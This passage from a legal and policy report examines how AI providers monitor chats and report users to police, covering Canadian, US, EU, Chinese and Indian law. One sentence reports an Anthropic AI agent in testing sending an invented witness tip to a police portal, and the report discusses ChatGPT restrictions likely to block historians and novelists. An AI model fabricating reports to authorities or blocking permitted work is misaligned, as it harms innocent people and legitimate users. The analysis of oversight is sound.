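It is much less clear whether a report would have prevented the killings. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But police had already visited the attacker's family home several times over mental health concerns. A warning about guns might have changed how they saw her, or it might simply have been added to an existing file. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautioned against assuming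 that the chatbot caused the attack or that one report would have stopped it.

OpenAI seems to have had no ready way to contact the Canadian police. According to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy*, a provincial official met the company the day after the shooting to discuss a possible Canadian office. OpenAI asked for an RCMP contact the following day, without telling the province that it might have evidence.

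### What followed in Canada

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa later in February. OpenAI then wrote to him that under its revised rules it would report the June 2025 account if the account were discovered today, and promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that in March Solomon also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP.

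By the end of April, Solomon was more cautious, warning that "hard cases make bad laws", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. He also noted that the technology had flagged the shooter and that people had decided not to escalate. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision.

The government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Bruno adds that companies would have to publish safety plans and answer to a new Digital Safety Commission, but he lists no duty to call the police. According to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the bill would probably cover ChatGPT and Claude, but probably not an assistant that only a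 company's own staff can use.

C-34 had not become law when CityNews published *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) on 29 September. British Columbia's attorney general had also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, agreed that no new offence was needed and expected the bill to make cases against AI companies easier to argue.

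The courts may create a duty to warn before any legislature does. In early September, Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia filed its own in California on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, observed that no court had ever applied the duty at issue in that case to an AI company. US law requires therapists to warn potential victims of credible threats, but two law professors quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* doubt the comparison. Bryan Choi said that a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University pointed out that, unlike AI companies, therapists are licensed and trained to assess threats.

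### The Florida arrest

Anthropic reported a Claude user to the police in September 2026. According to the arrest report, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's monitor flagged the chat, and a human reviewer decided to refer it. Police arrested her at home without incident. In the court records, Tom's Hardware found a felony charge dated 30 September under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism.

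She told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish report, adds that she reportedly denied planning an attack and that a court has yet to decide whether she is guilty.

On the reported facts, the referral was reasonable. A named target and a new gun, one day apart, are about as much warning as a reviewer can expect. The charge is more troubling, because the Florida law covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". If prosecutors rely on Anthropic's staff being able to read the chat, the company's own monitoring would help make a private note a crime. The same words would be harder to prosecute if they were written in a paper diary, or in an enclave that nobody could look into.

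Other reports in 2026 had different outcomes. In August a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him. The same month, a 22-year-old in San Antonio faced a felony charge over questions to Claude about a shooting at a nearby primary school. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a March message about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

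A person made the final decision in the Florida referral, and there is good reason for people to keep making these decisions. During testing, one of Anthropic's own AI agents sent an invented witness tip to a police murder-tip portal, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. The article also describes federal judge Jed Rakoff's ruling that a defendant's conversations with Claude had no attorney-client privilege. A user who confides in a chatbot therefore lacks the legal protection she would have with a lawyer, whether or not the provider reports her.

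### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way for others to check the number. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, the referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. That report doesn't separate attacks with mass-casualty weapons from attacks with guns or knives.

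OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives some figures for comparison:

| Contact with authorities | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Government requests for other data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
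| Reports about child sexual abuse material | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

OpenAI apparently volunteers information about violence to authorities far more often than governments ask for it in an emergency. A transparency report that counts only government requests would therefore miss most of this contact with authorities. Anthropic's report listed no emergency requests for the second half of 2025, but it doesn't count referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

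OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, had called for similar reporting in March, arguing that companies should disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. These totals would be much more informative if they also showed how many referrals the police acted on and how many proved groundless. Without those figures, readers couldn't tell whether 200 referrals had saved lives, sent officers to the homes of harmless people, or both.

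### Pressure to move from catastrophe to ordinary violence

OpenAI and Anthropic were already looking for ordinary violence before these cases, which put pressure on them to do more with the flags. OpenAI's statement that it would now report the June 2025 account is clear evidence that it lowered its threshold for reporting. Solomon's request in March would have applied a lower threshold to people whom reviewers had already decided not to report.

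According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also said in its October announcement that ChatGPT would restrict details of past mass attacks, including the weapons used, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A historian of terrorism or a crime novelist could easily run into these limits.

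More pressure is coming from a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism gave the inquiry a list of more than 30 cases, with over 70 deaths, in which attackers had used AI. HeadTopics reports that ChatGPT refused only 48% of the group's requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, replied that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. That may explain the number of cases, but it doesn't explain the lower refusal rate. The list also doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

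There is a serious case for widening the scope beyond catastrophic weapons. Shootings are far more common than biological attacks, and a reviewer who reads a credible plan to kill schoolchildren can hardly ignore it just because it falls outside the list. The Florida case did not require a new monitor.

The main practical objection is the volume of reports. A YouTube executive told the same inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Violent talk is also hard to interpret. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted by TechCentral.ie, said that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. He thinks only behaviour across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. Chinmayi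 Sharma warned that monitors could disproportionately flag the way minority groups express themselves. People might also stop using chatbots to talk through their darkest thoughts.

Providers have an incentive to report more. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over harm to its users and others, and in October eight US states sued it, alleging, among other things, that it helped users plan violence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. A person whom the police question because of a mistaken report has much less power to impose consequences on the company.

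Expanding what a monitor detects is most dangerous where providers have promised not to look. A customer may accept a classifier for catastrophic weapons inside an enclave because it can report almost nothing else. After another school shooting, politicians would probably ask why it couldn't also detect guns. It would be safer to monitor for ordinary violence with separate systems, under their own rules, on consumer services that tell users staff may read flagged chats.

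### What US law allows

The main US statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), restricts companies' access to their users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists four exceptions for providers: the user's consent, the ordinary course of business, protection of the provider's rights and property, and emergencies. Under the emergency exception, a provider may tell the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The police can also demand information through legal process.

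The emergency exception fits the Florida threat well but a slow weapons project much less well, for the same reason that OpenAI's threshold does. Anthropic's standard of serious harm to property also seems to go beyond the exception. In such cases a provider would probably have to rely on users' consent through its privacy policy, which is the weaker ground if a court doubts that users understood what they had agreed to.

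The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. Under the private search doctrine, it doesn't apply when a company searches its own service and hands over what it finds. A company's search can still count as the government's if officials encourage it or take part in it enough. An American official who pressed a provider to search old chats, as Solomon pressed OpenAI, might therefore give a defendant grounds to challenge the evidence.

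Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, providers must report child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Providers have no duty to search for the material, and federal appeals courts have upheld the law for that reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remained free not to search.

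Legal protection for data that companies hold has grown in recent decades. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to third parties, such as banks. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for mobile phone location records. Courts have since considered three factors: how revealing the data is, how broad and comprehensive it is, and whether its collection is "inescapable and automatic". De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations have a strong claim to protection on the first factor. The claim is weakest on the third, because users choose what to type, though it would become stronger if AI were built into every phone and office program.

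### A duty to report, keep records or monitor

A law against catastrophic misuse could require providers to report what they find. The best argument for this is that it shares information among competing companies without ordering anyone to search, which makes it the safest option constitutionally. California's legislature passed a version of this requirement in SB 1047, which would have made developers report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed the bill.

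The strongest objection to requiring providers to report, but not to monitor, is that it may discourage monitoring, since a provider that doesn't monitor has nothing to report. De Mello Barreto compares this with Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' devices or encrypt the exchanges. Lawsuits over a failure to warn create the same incentive. Much of the case against OpenAI rests on what its staff had seen, so a company that had never flagged the account would have been easier to defend.

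The child protection model is also an imperfect fit for catastrophic misuse, because an abuse image is itself illegal, whereas a question about growing a virus is usually legal and innocent. Most flags for catastrophic misuse are probably wrong, so a law requiring providers to report every flag would mostly give the police the names of scientists. Providers should have to report an exchange only after a qualified person has read it and concluded that someone is attempting to cause mass harm.

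A duty to keep records would let investigators reconstruct a project that took months, even if no monitor had noticed it at the time. The precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record their customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the records had a clear connection to law enforcement and the government still needed legal process to see them.

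The argument against record-keeping is that it would force every provider to store huge numbers of mostly innocent conversations, which courts could order them to disclose for other purposes, as in the New York Times case. Record-keeping would also end zero data retention for the customers who need it most. A law requiring providers to keep only scores and account identifiers would be closer to the bank model, but much less useful to investigators.

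Only a legal duty would directly address providers that choose not to monitor. An attacker can pick the least watchful company, so voluntary monitoring by the others protects the public less than it seems to. But a legally required search would probably count as a government search. The private search doctrine would then no longer apply, and a court might exclude the evidence, so the duty could make a real attacker harder to convict. The government would also decide what providers searched for, and the reaction to Tumbler Ridge suggests that it would soon face demands to widen the search.

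A narrow duty to report confirmed attempts at mass harm therefore looks like the best starting point, even though it gives providers a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by requiring the providers of the most capable models to publish whether they monitor, for which harms, and how their monitors perform in independent tests. Providers would still be free not to search, which mattered in *Rosenow*, but their customers and the public would know. The duty would cover only weapons projects and large-scale cyberattacks, so it would not need to require that the harm be imminent. Threats like the one in Florida could stay under the emergency exception, which already lets a provider call the police.

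## Data-protection and data-location law across borders

A US provider that reports an American user to the FBI has to follow US law, but if the user is in Germany, several other laws also apply. Suppose a researcher at a Frankfurt hospital studies infections that last for months in patients with weak immune systems. She pastes part of a patient's history and the genetic sequence of his virus into an American provider's model, and asks which mutations might explain why his antibody treatment stopped working. The provider's biology classifier flags the exchange as possible weapons work. The provider has now scanned a German patient's medical details, and may store them, show them to a reviewer in California and pass them to the FBI.

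### Scanning the prompt

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation handles information about an identifiable person, even if only software reads it. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. When a hospital researcher uses a model, the hospital is the controller and the model's provider is its processor. Monitoring for weapons-related misuse doesn't fit this arrangement well, because the hospital didn't ask for it and may be unable to turn it off. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the hospital couldn't turn it off even with zero data retention. Article 28 treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller, so the provider probably needs its own legal basis for the monitoring.

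Article 6 lists six legal bases, and most of them don't justify this monitoring. The researcher's consent counts for little if she needs the tool for her job, and the patient can't have consented because he has never heard of the provider. The contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data it is, and neither has signed one. A legal obligation or public-interest task must have a basis in EU or member-state law, so an American statute wouldn't count. The "vital interests" basis suits an emergency better than routine scanning of everybody's prompts.

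The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The provider would have to show that it has a genuine interest, that the scan is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Preventing mass harm easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, but a narrow scope helps. A classifier that returns one score for biological weapons is much easier to justify than software that summarises everything a user has discussed. Article 5 also requires the provider to specify its purpose in advance. "Safety" may be too vague, particularly at a company that has used the word to cover slowing down rival AI developers.

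Health data is probably the hardest part of the case. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The exceptions for substantial public interest and for serious cross-border threats to health both need a law that authorises the processing, and no EU law expressly authorises AI companies to scan prompts for weapons work. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a mixed set of data collected together if even one item in it is sensitive. This leaves the provider little room to argue that it has no interest in the patient's illness and that his details merely happened to be in the text.

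The hospital can avoid much of this by removing the patient's name and anything else that could identify him before it sends the text. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the person. The researcher would still be identifiable from her account.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Sending one question to a weaker model is unlikely to qualify, but suspending a researcher from a tool she depends on might. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. A provider therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every suspension the classifier recommends. The employee usually has to read the exchange to know enough to disagree, so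 complying with Article 22 can expose the patient's details to another person.

### Keeping the exchange

The GDPR requires a provider to keep personal data no longer than necessary for the purpose of processing it, but it sets no maximum number of days and doesn't protect trade secrets as such. Willing's claim that storing regulated firms' proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too strong. Anthropic would still have to explain why it needs to keep every exchange for 30 days, including the great majority that its classifiers score as harmless.

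German law is stricter about where the data goes. Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code lets hospitals process health data in the cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a few states with equivalent status, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has formally found adequate. The company that processes the data also needs an establishment in Germany. Section 203 of the Criminal Code, on medical secrecy, lets a hospital share patients' secrets with an outside service only as far as necessary to use the service. That may cover sharing them to get help with a research question, but it's far from obvious that it covers sharing them to investigate the researcher.

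Choosing a data centre in Frankfurt doesn't remove the retention problem, because Anthropic's 30-day rule applies in a German cloud region too.

A recent opinion at the Court of Justice suggests that the way data is stored could affect whether a law requiring its retention is lawful. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's opinion on a Belgian law covering traffic and location data. Judges often follow such opinions but need not. Szpunar thought that a state could require companies to retain this data about everyone if each category was stored in a genuinely watertight compartment, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. He found the Belgian law unacceptable partly because it let companies decide what to keep and for how long. Prompts reveal far more than traffic data, so his reasoning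 may not extend to them. Still, a government that wanted AI providers to keep records would have a better chance of defending the law if it also prescribed the technical separation.

### A reviewer in California

If a reviewer at the provider's American offices opens the exchange, the GDPR's transfer rules (Chapter V) apply, even if the file stays on its server in Frankfurt. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, counts remote access by a company in another country as a transfer. The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, the European Commission's formal finding that a country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's.

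The Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions for the United States, as Satish (2026) recounts in *Third Time's the Charm*. The second case, in 2020, is known as *Schrems II* after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The Court objected to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. It held that this surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The Court let companies keep using standard contractual clauses, a set of data-protection promises approved by the Commission, but required them to check whether the destination country's law would defeat those promises.

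The Commission's third attempt, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, is still in force. It limits surveillance through an executive order and gives Europeans a new Data Protection Review Court. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). If the provider is one of them, it has a valid ground for showing the exchange to its Californian reviewer.

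Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reported the judgment on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026. Scott (2026) had reported in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the judges would hear arguments no earlier than the end of 2026.

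American oversight has weakened since the Commission approved the framework. In January 2025, the US removed three of the five members of the board that reviews intelligence agencies' privacy safeguards, which left it without a quorum. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The framework explicitly relies on the FTC's independence, so the European regulators asked the Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. Schrems is preparing a new case on the same point.

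Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official quoted by Duball, replied that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework rather than government access. That distinction is accurate, but the commercial side also matters to the Frankfurt hospital, because the FTC would be the agency to act if the provider promised to use flagged exchanges only to counter weapons threats and then used them for something else. The General Court's judgment doesn't settle the matter, because it assessed the framework as it stood in 2023.

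If the framework ended, most companies would use standard contractual clauses instead. That may not be enough for this hospital, because Section 393 requires an adequacy decision for any cloud processing in the United States, and a contract can't replace one. After *Schrems II*, the European Data Protection Board advised encrypting data before export, but it couldn't find an effective technical measure for cloud services that need the data in readable form, as most AI providers do. Unlawful transfers could also be expensive. Satish notes that in *Bindl v Commission* (2025) the General Court awarded an individual damages for one, which may encourage mass claims.

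### Telling the police

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an EU country may recognise an order for personal data from a foreign court or authority only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a company may still give data to foreign police if it has another ground for transfer under Chapter V and a legal basis under Article 6, although people often read Article 48 as a ban on this.

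If the provider contacts the FBI on its own initiative, Article 48 doesn't apply because nobody has ordered the transfer. The provider would probably rely on Article 49, which permits occasional transfers for important reasons of public interest or to protect someone's life. EU or German law must recognise that public interest, and preventing a biological attack would surely qualify. But the provider would also have to show that the transfer was necessary, which is difficult if its only evidence is a question that any specialist in chronic infections might ask.

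The German police are the more natural recipient. They can visit the hospital, and a report to them raises far fewer problems under Chapter V. If the provider hosts content for its users, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may require a report. A host that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. German criminal law also punishes anyone who fails to report certain planned crimes, including murder and mass poisoning, after credibly learning of them in time to prevent them. A reviewer's findings might count as credible knowledge of a plan, though a classifier's score would not.

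### Does EU law require or forbid monitoring?

Article 8 of the DSA bans EU governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. It doesn't stop a company from monitoring voluntarily, and under Article 7, companies that look for illegal content in good faith don't lose their immunity for what users post just for doing so.

Lawyers disagree about how far the DSA covers chatbots. It applies to services that transmit or cache other people's information, or store it at their request. A model does none of these things when it writes a new answer. But the provider also stores the researcher's chat history and any files she uploads, which looks like hosting, and a chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine. A court could therefore apply the DSA to only some parts of a chatbot. The ban on general monitoring duties would then protect her saved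 conversations but perhaps not her live exchanges with the model. A law that made providers scan every live prompt would still have to satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", to deal with misuse after release. They must assess and reduce the risks that arise from the models' use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. As Ansari pointed out, the Act's threshold for these models, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, does not address what happens when people use them, but the duties that follow from it cover use.

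The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it helps a provider show that it complies. Under the code, providers must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and cyberattacks. The code lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, and providers should keep watching a model's risks after release. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The researcher's flagged question is not such an incident because it has caused no harm.

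A provider has only a weak argument that the AI Act makes its scan a legal obligation under the GDPR, as long as the Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider. The argument would be stronger if the AI Office told a particular company to monitor for biological weapons. Even then, the provider would have to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR separately, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules intact.

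### The temporary rule on scanning for child abuse

The closest EU precedent is the law that lets messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the GDPR alone governed such scanning until December 2020. A reform of telecoms law then brought webmail and messaging apps under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, so companies needed an exemption, which this law provides.

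EU law probably still treats chatbots as it treated messaging apps before the reform. It defines an interpersonal communications service as one that connects people with each other, and the Frankfurt researcher is writing to a machine. Her provider would then need no exemption, but it would also have no special law to rely on. A chatbot built into a group chat could well count as part of an interpersonal communications service.

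The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, couldn't agree on an extension. They adopted a replacement in July, which runs until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* (2026). The final text, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. It also sets conditions that many weapons monitors would have trouble meeting:

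| Condition for child-abuse scanning | How a weapons monitor compares |
|---|---|
| Detecting child sexual abuse is the sole purpose | Claude Fable 5's classifiers also covered work on rival AI models |
| Software that scans text can detect suspicious patterns but can't "deduce the substance" of a message | A probe that returns one number might pass. A model that summarises an account would not |
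| A person confirms grooming or previously unknown material before any report | OpenAI and Anthropic describe human review before a referral |
| The company deletes data at once if it finds nothing suspicious, and otherwise within 12 months of detection | Anthropic's default is to keep all exchanges with its most capable models for at least 30 days |
| Yearly reports give error rates and the outcome of complaints | Providers publish some error rates but nothing this regular |

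Companies must also consult a data-protection authority before they use a scanning technology. This law lifts the ePrivacy prohibition but provides no legal basis under the GDPR, so companies must still justify the scan under Article 6. A similar law on weapons would also need to authorise the processing of health data.

Parliament and the Council are still negotiating permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article from a community news site, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wanted to limit it to known images and particular users, with prior approval. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der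 Überwachung* on 2 December that important points remained open, with the talks due to end on 8 December.

Supporters of scanning point to the months without a law. The centre-right EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* claims that authorities missed up to 55,000 reports a day, and that voluntary searches had led to four out of five criminal investigations. The group was campaigning for the law, and a count of reports doesn't show how many were correct. More than 600 scientists wrote in an open letter that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images, calls such objections misconceptions and thinks searching only individual suspects would be a mistake.

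The scientists' objection also applies to monitoring for weapons misuse, because software has to infer the writer's intent, as it does with grooming. Parliament's model wouldn't work well either, because a judge can approve a search only of an account whose owner is already a suspect, and the monitor exists mainly to find people nobody suspects.

### American demands for data in Frankfurt

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. If prosecutors in Virginia obtained a warrant for the researcher's conversations, the provider would have to produce them from its servers in Frankfurt. It could be held in contempt of court if it refused, but complying could breach Article 48 of the GDPR. Companies that break the GDPR's transfer rules can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide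 turnover.

The Act gives companies a special way to challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the other country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one. The EU opened negotiations in 2019, but until it reaches an agreement, the provider would have to rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh another country's interests.

The CLOUD Act extends existing US legal orders to data stored abroad, and a warrant for someone's messages still requires a judge and probable cause. It does not give Washington open access to European servers, as German critics sometimes suggest. Section 702 is the better reason for concern, because it allows US intelligence agencies to target foreigners without an individual warrant. The EU has claimed reach similar to that of the CLOUD Act. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply in August 2026,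 prosecutors in one member state can order many online services that operate in the EU to produce data wherever it is stored.

### The same flag in China and India

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to stop generating illegal content, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If providers discover that a user is doing something illegal, they must warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep records and report the activity. The banned content includes incitement to subvert state power and material that damages the country's image, so providers have to monitor political speech as well as content about weapons. The measures also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep identifiable inputs, but these limits give users little protection from being reported.

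China restricts sending evidence abroad more tightly than the EU does. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law and Article 36 of the Data Security Law both prohibit giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Article 48 of the GDPR covers only compliance with a foreign order, but neither Chinese provision has that limit, so both seem to cover voluntary tips as well. A Chinese company that warned the FBI directly about a planned attack could face a fine of up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. Even sharing a person's details with a foreign business partner would normally require that person's separate consent and an approved export route, such as a standard contract or, for larger volumes, a security assessment.

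The state's own access is much wider. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* notes that Article 18 of China's Counter-Terrorism Law obliges internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption. If the Frankfurt hospital chose a Chinese provider to escape the CLOUD Act, its patient's data would be exposed to these laws instead. The EU also has not issued an adequacy decision for China.

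India is more permissive. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general legitimate-interests basis, but it exempts processing to prevent, detect or investigate offences under Indian law from most of its duties, including its limits on transfers abroad. A provider would therefore have a much clearer legal footing for scanning a Mumbai hospital's prompts for weapons work than a Frankfurt hospital's. Companies may send data to any country that the government hasn't restricted, but rules published in November 2025 let the government set conditions for making Indians' data available to a foreign state or its agencies. India could use that power to stop American providers from reporting its citizens to the FBI. The main duties were due to take effect 18 months after the rules were published.

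India also requires large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or a designated authority orders it in serious cases. That duty doesn't obviously fit a chatbot, where the first sender is already the account holder.

### Three ways to handle the Frankfurt flag

The hospital could accept the provider's normal retention, keep the monitoring records itself, or use a model and a monitor that both run in a secure enclave in Frankfurt and discard the text.

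| Legal problem | Provider keeps the text | Hospital keeps the records | Enclave in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for scanning, including health data | Remains | Remains | Remains, but the provider can better justify the intrusion |
| Length of storage | The provider must justify it | The hospital must justify it too | Mostly disappears |
| Transfer of the text to an American reviewer | Needs a ground under Chapter V | Disappears unless the hospital sends the text | Disappears unless the hospital sends the text |
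| Transfer of the alert | Same ground as the text | Remains | Remains |
| US warrant for the text | The provider must produce it | The provider may have nothing but the alert | The provider may have nothing but the alert |
| Reporting a real plot | The provider has the evidence | The hospital has the evidence | Possibly nobody has the evidence |

Customer-held storage would solve the hospital's most urgent problem, because nobody in California needs to see the patient's details. But the alert is also personal data if the provider can connect it to the researcher. It marks her as a possible bioweapons suspect, which could harm her more than a leak of her question. Sending the alert to the United States requires a legal ground under Chapter V, even if the conversation stays in Germany. Labelling alerts with a code that only the hospital can match to a name would greatly reduce the risk to her.

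The hospital also takes on new duties. It would be monitoring an employee, and in Germany a works council, or the staff council in a public hospital, normally has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff. The hospital would probably also need a data-protection impact assessment. Its security staff, rather than the provider's, would have to decide whether what they read amounted to a planned crime that they must report.

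The CLOUD Act may still reach records in customer-held storage. The storage services that Willing lists for Anthropic's system belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a US warrant could go to one of them instead of to the AI provider. Encryption protects the hospital only if the cloud company can't use the key, so a key kept in the hospital's own hardware gives stronger protection than one kept in the same company's key service.

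An enclave in Frankfurt removes the most legal obstacles. It satisfies the German rule on location, leaves no text to obtain with a warrant and lets the provider argue that it has used the least intrusive method available. The GDPR still applies, because automated reading in a sealed chip counts as processing, and the provider would have to satisfy Article 9. An American court or intelligence agency might also try to make the provider change the software to copy future conversations. Attestation could reveal the change, provided that the hospital's own computers verified it.

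Deleting the text can also work against the researcher. If the provider suspends her account, the GDPR gives her a right to see the data it holds about her, and Article 22 may give her a right to contest the decision before a person. But if the provider has deleted the exchange, she would receive only a category, a severity level and a date. The hospital could keep its own encrypted copy of flagged exchanges for a few weeks. This would let her defend herself, but German investigators could demand the copy.

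## What states could agree to share or verify

Data-protection law limits what a provider may do with a flag on the Frankfurt researcher, but it doesn't settle what governments should tell each other about misuse. If a Chinese company's monitor found someone in Frankfurt trying to make a nerve agent, the German government would want to know. No agreement deals specifically with such cases, so Chinese officials would have to decide for themselves whether to pass on a warning, and German officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

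### Six forms of cooperation

The table lists six things that states could share, starting with the one that requires a government to give up the least control over its own people and companies.

| What states share | Who sends what to whom | What a distrustful state would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat categories and test sets | Experts exchange definitions and sample prompts, and each country tests its own monitors | The prompts reveal what the sender knows about weapons |
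| Aggregate counts | Providers report totals to their own government, which passes on national figures | Rivals use high figures as propaganda, or report zero themselves |
| Technical indicators | Providers or cyber agencies exchange attackers' network addresses, malware fingerprints and jailbreak methods | The recipient's spies learn which of their operations the sender has spotted |
| Reports on named suspects | One country's authority sends a name and evidence to the authority where the suspect lives | The recipient persecutes a dissident or recruits a scientist |
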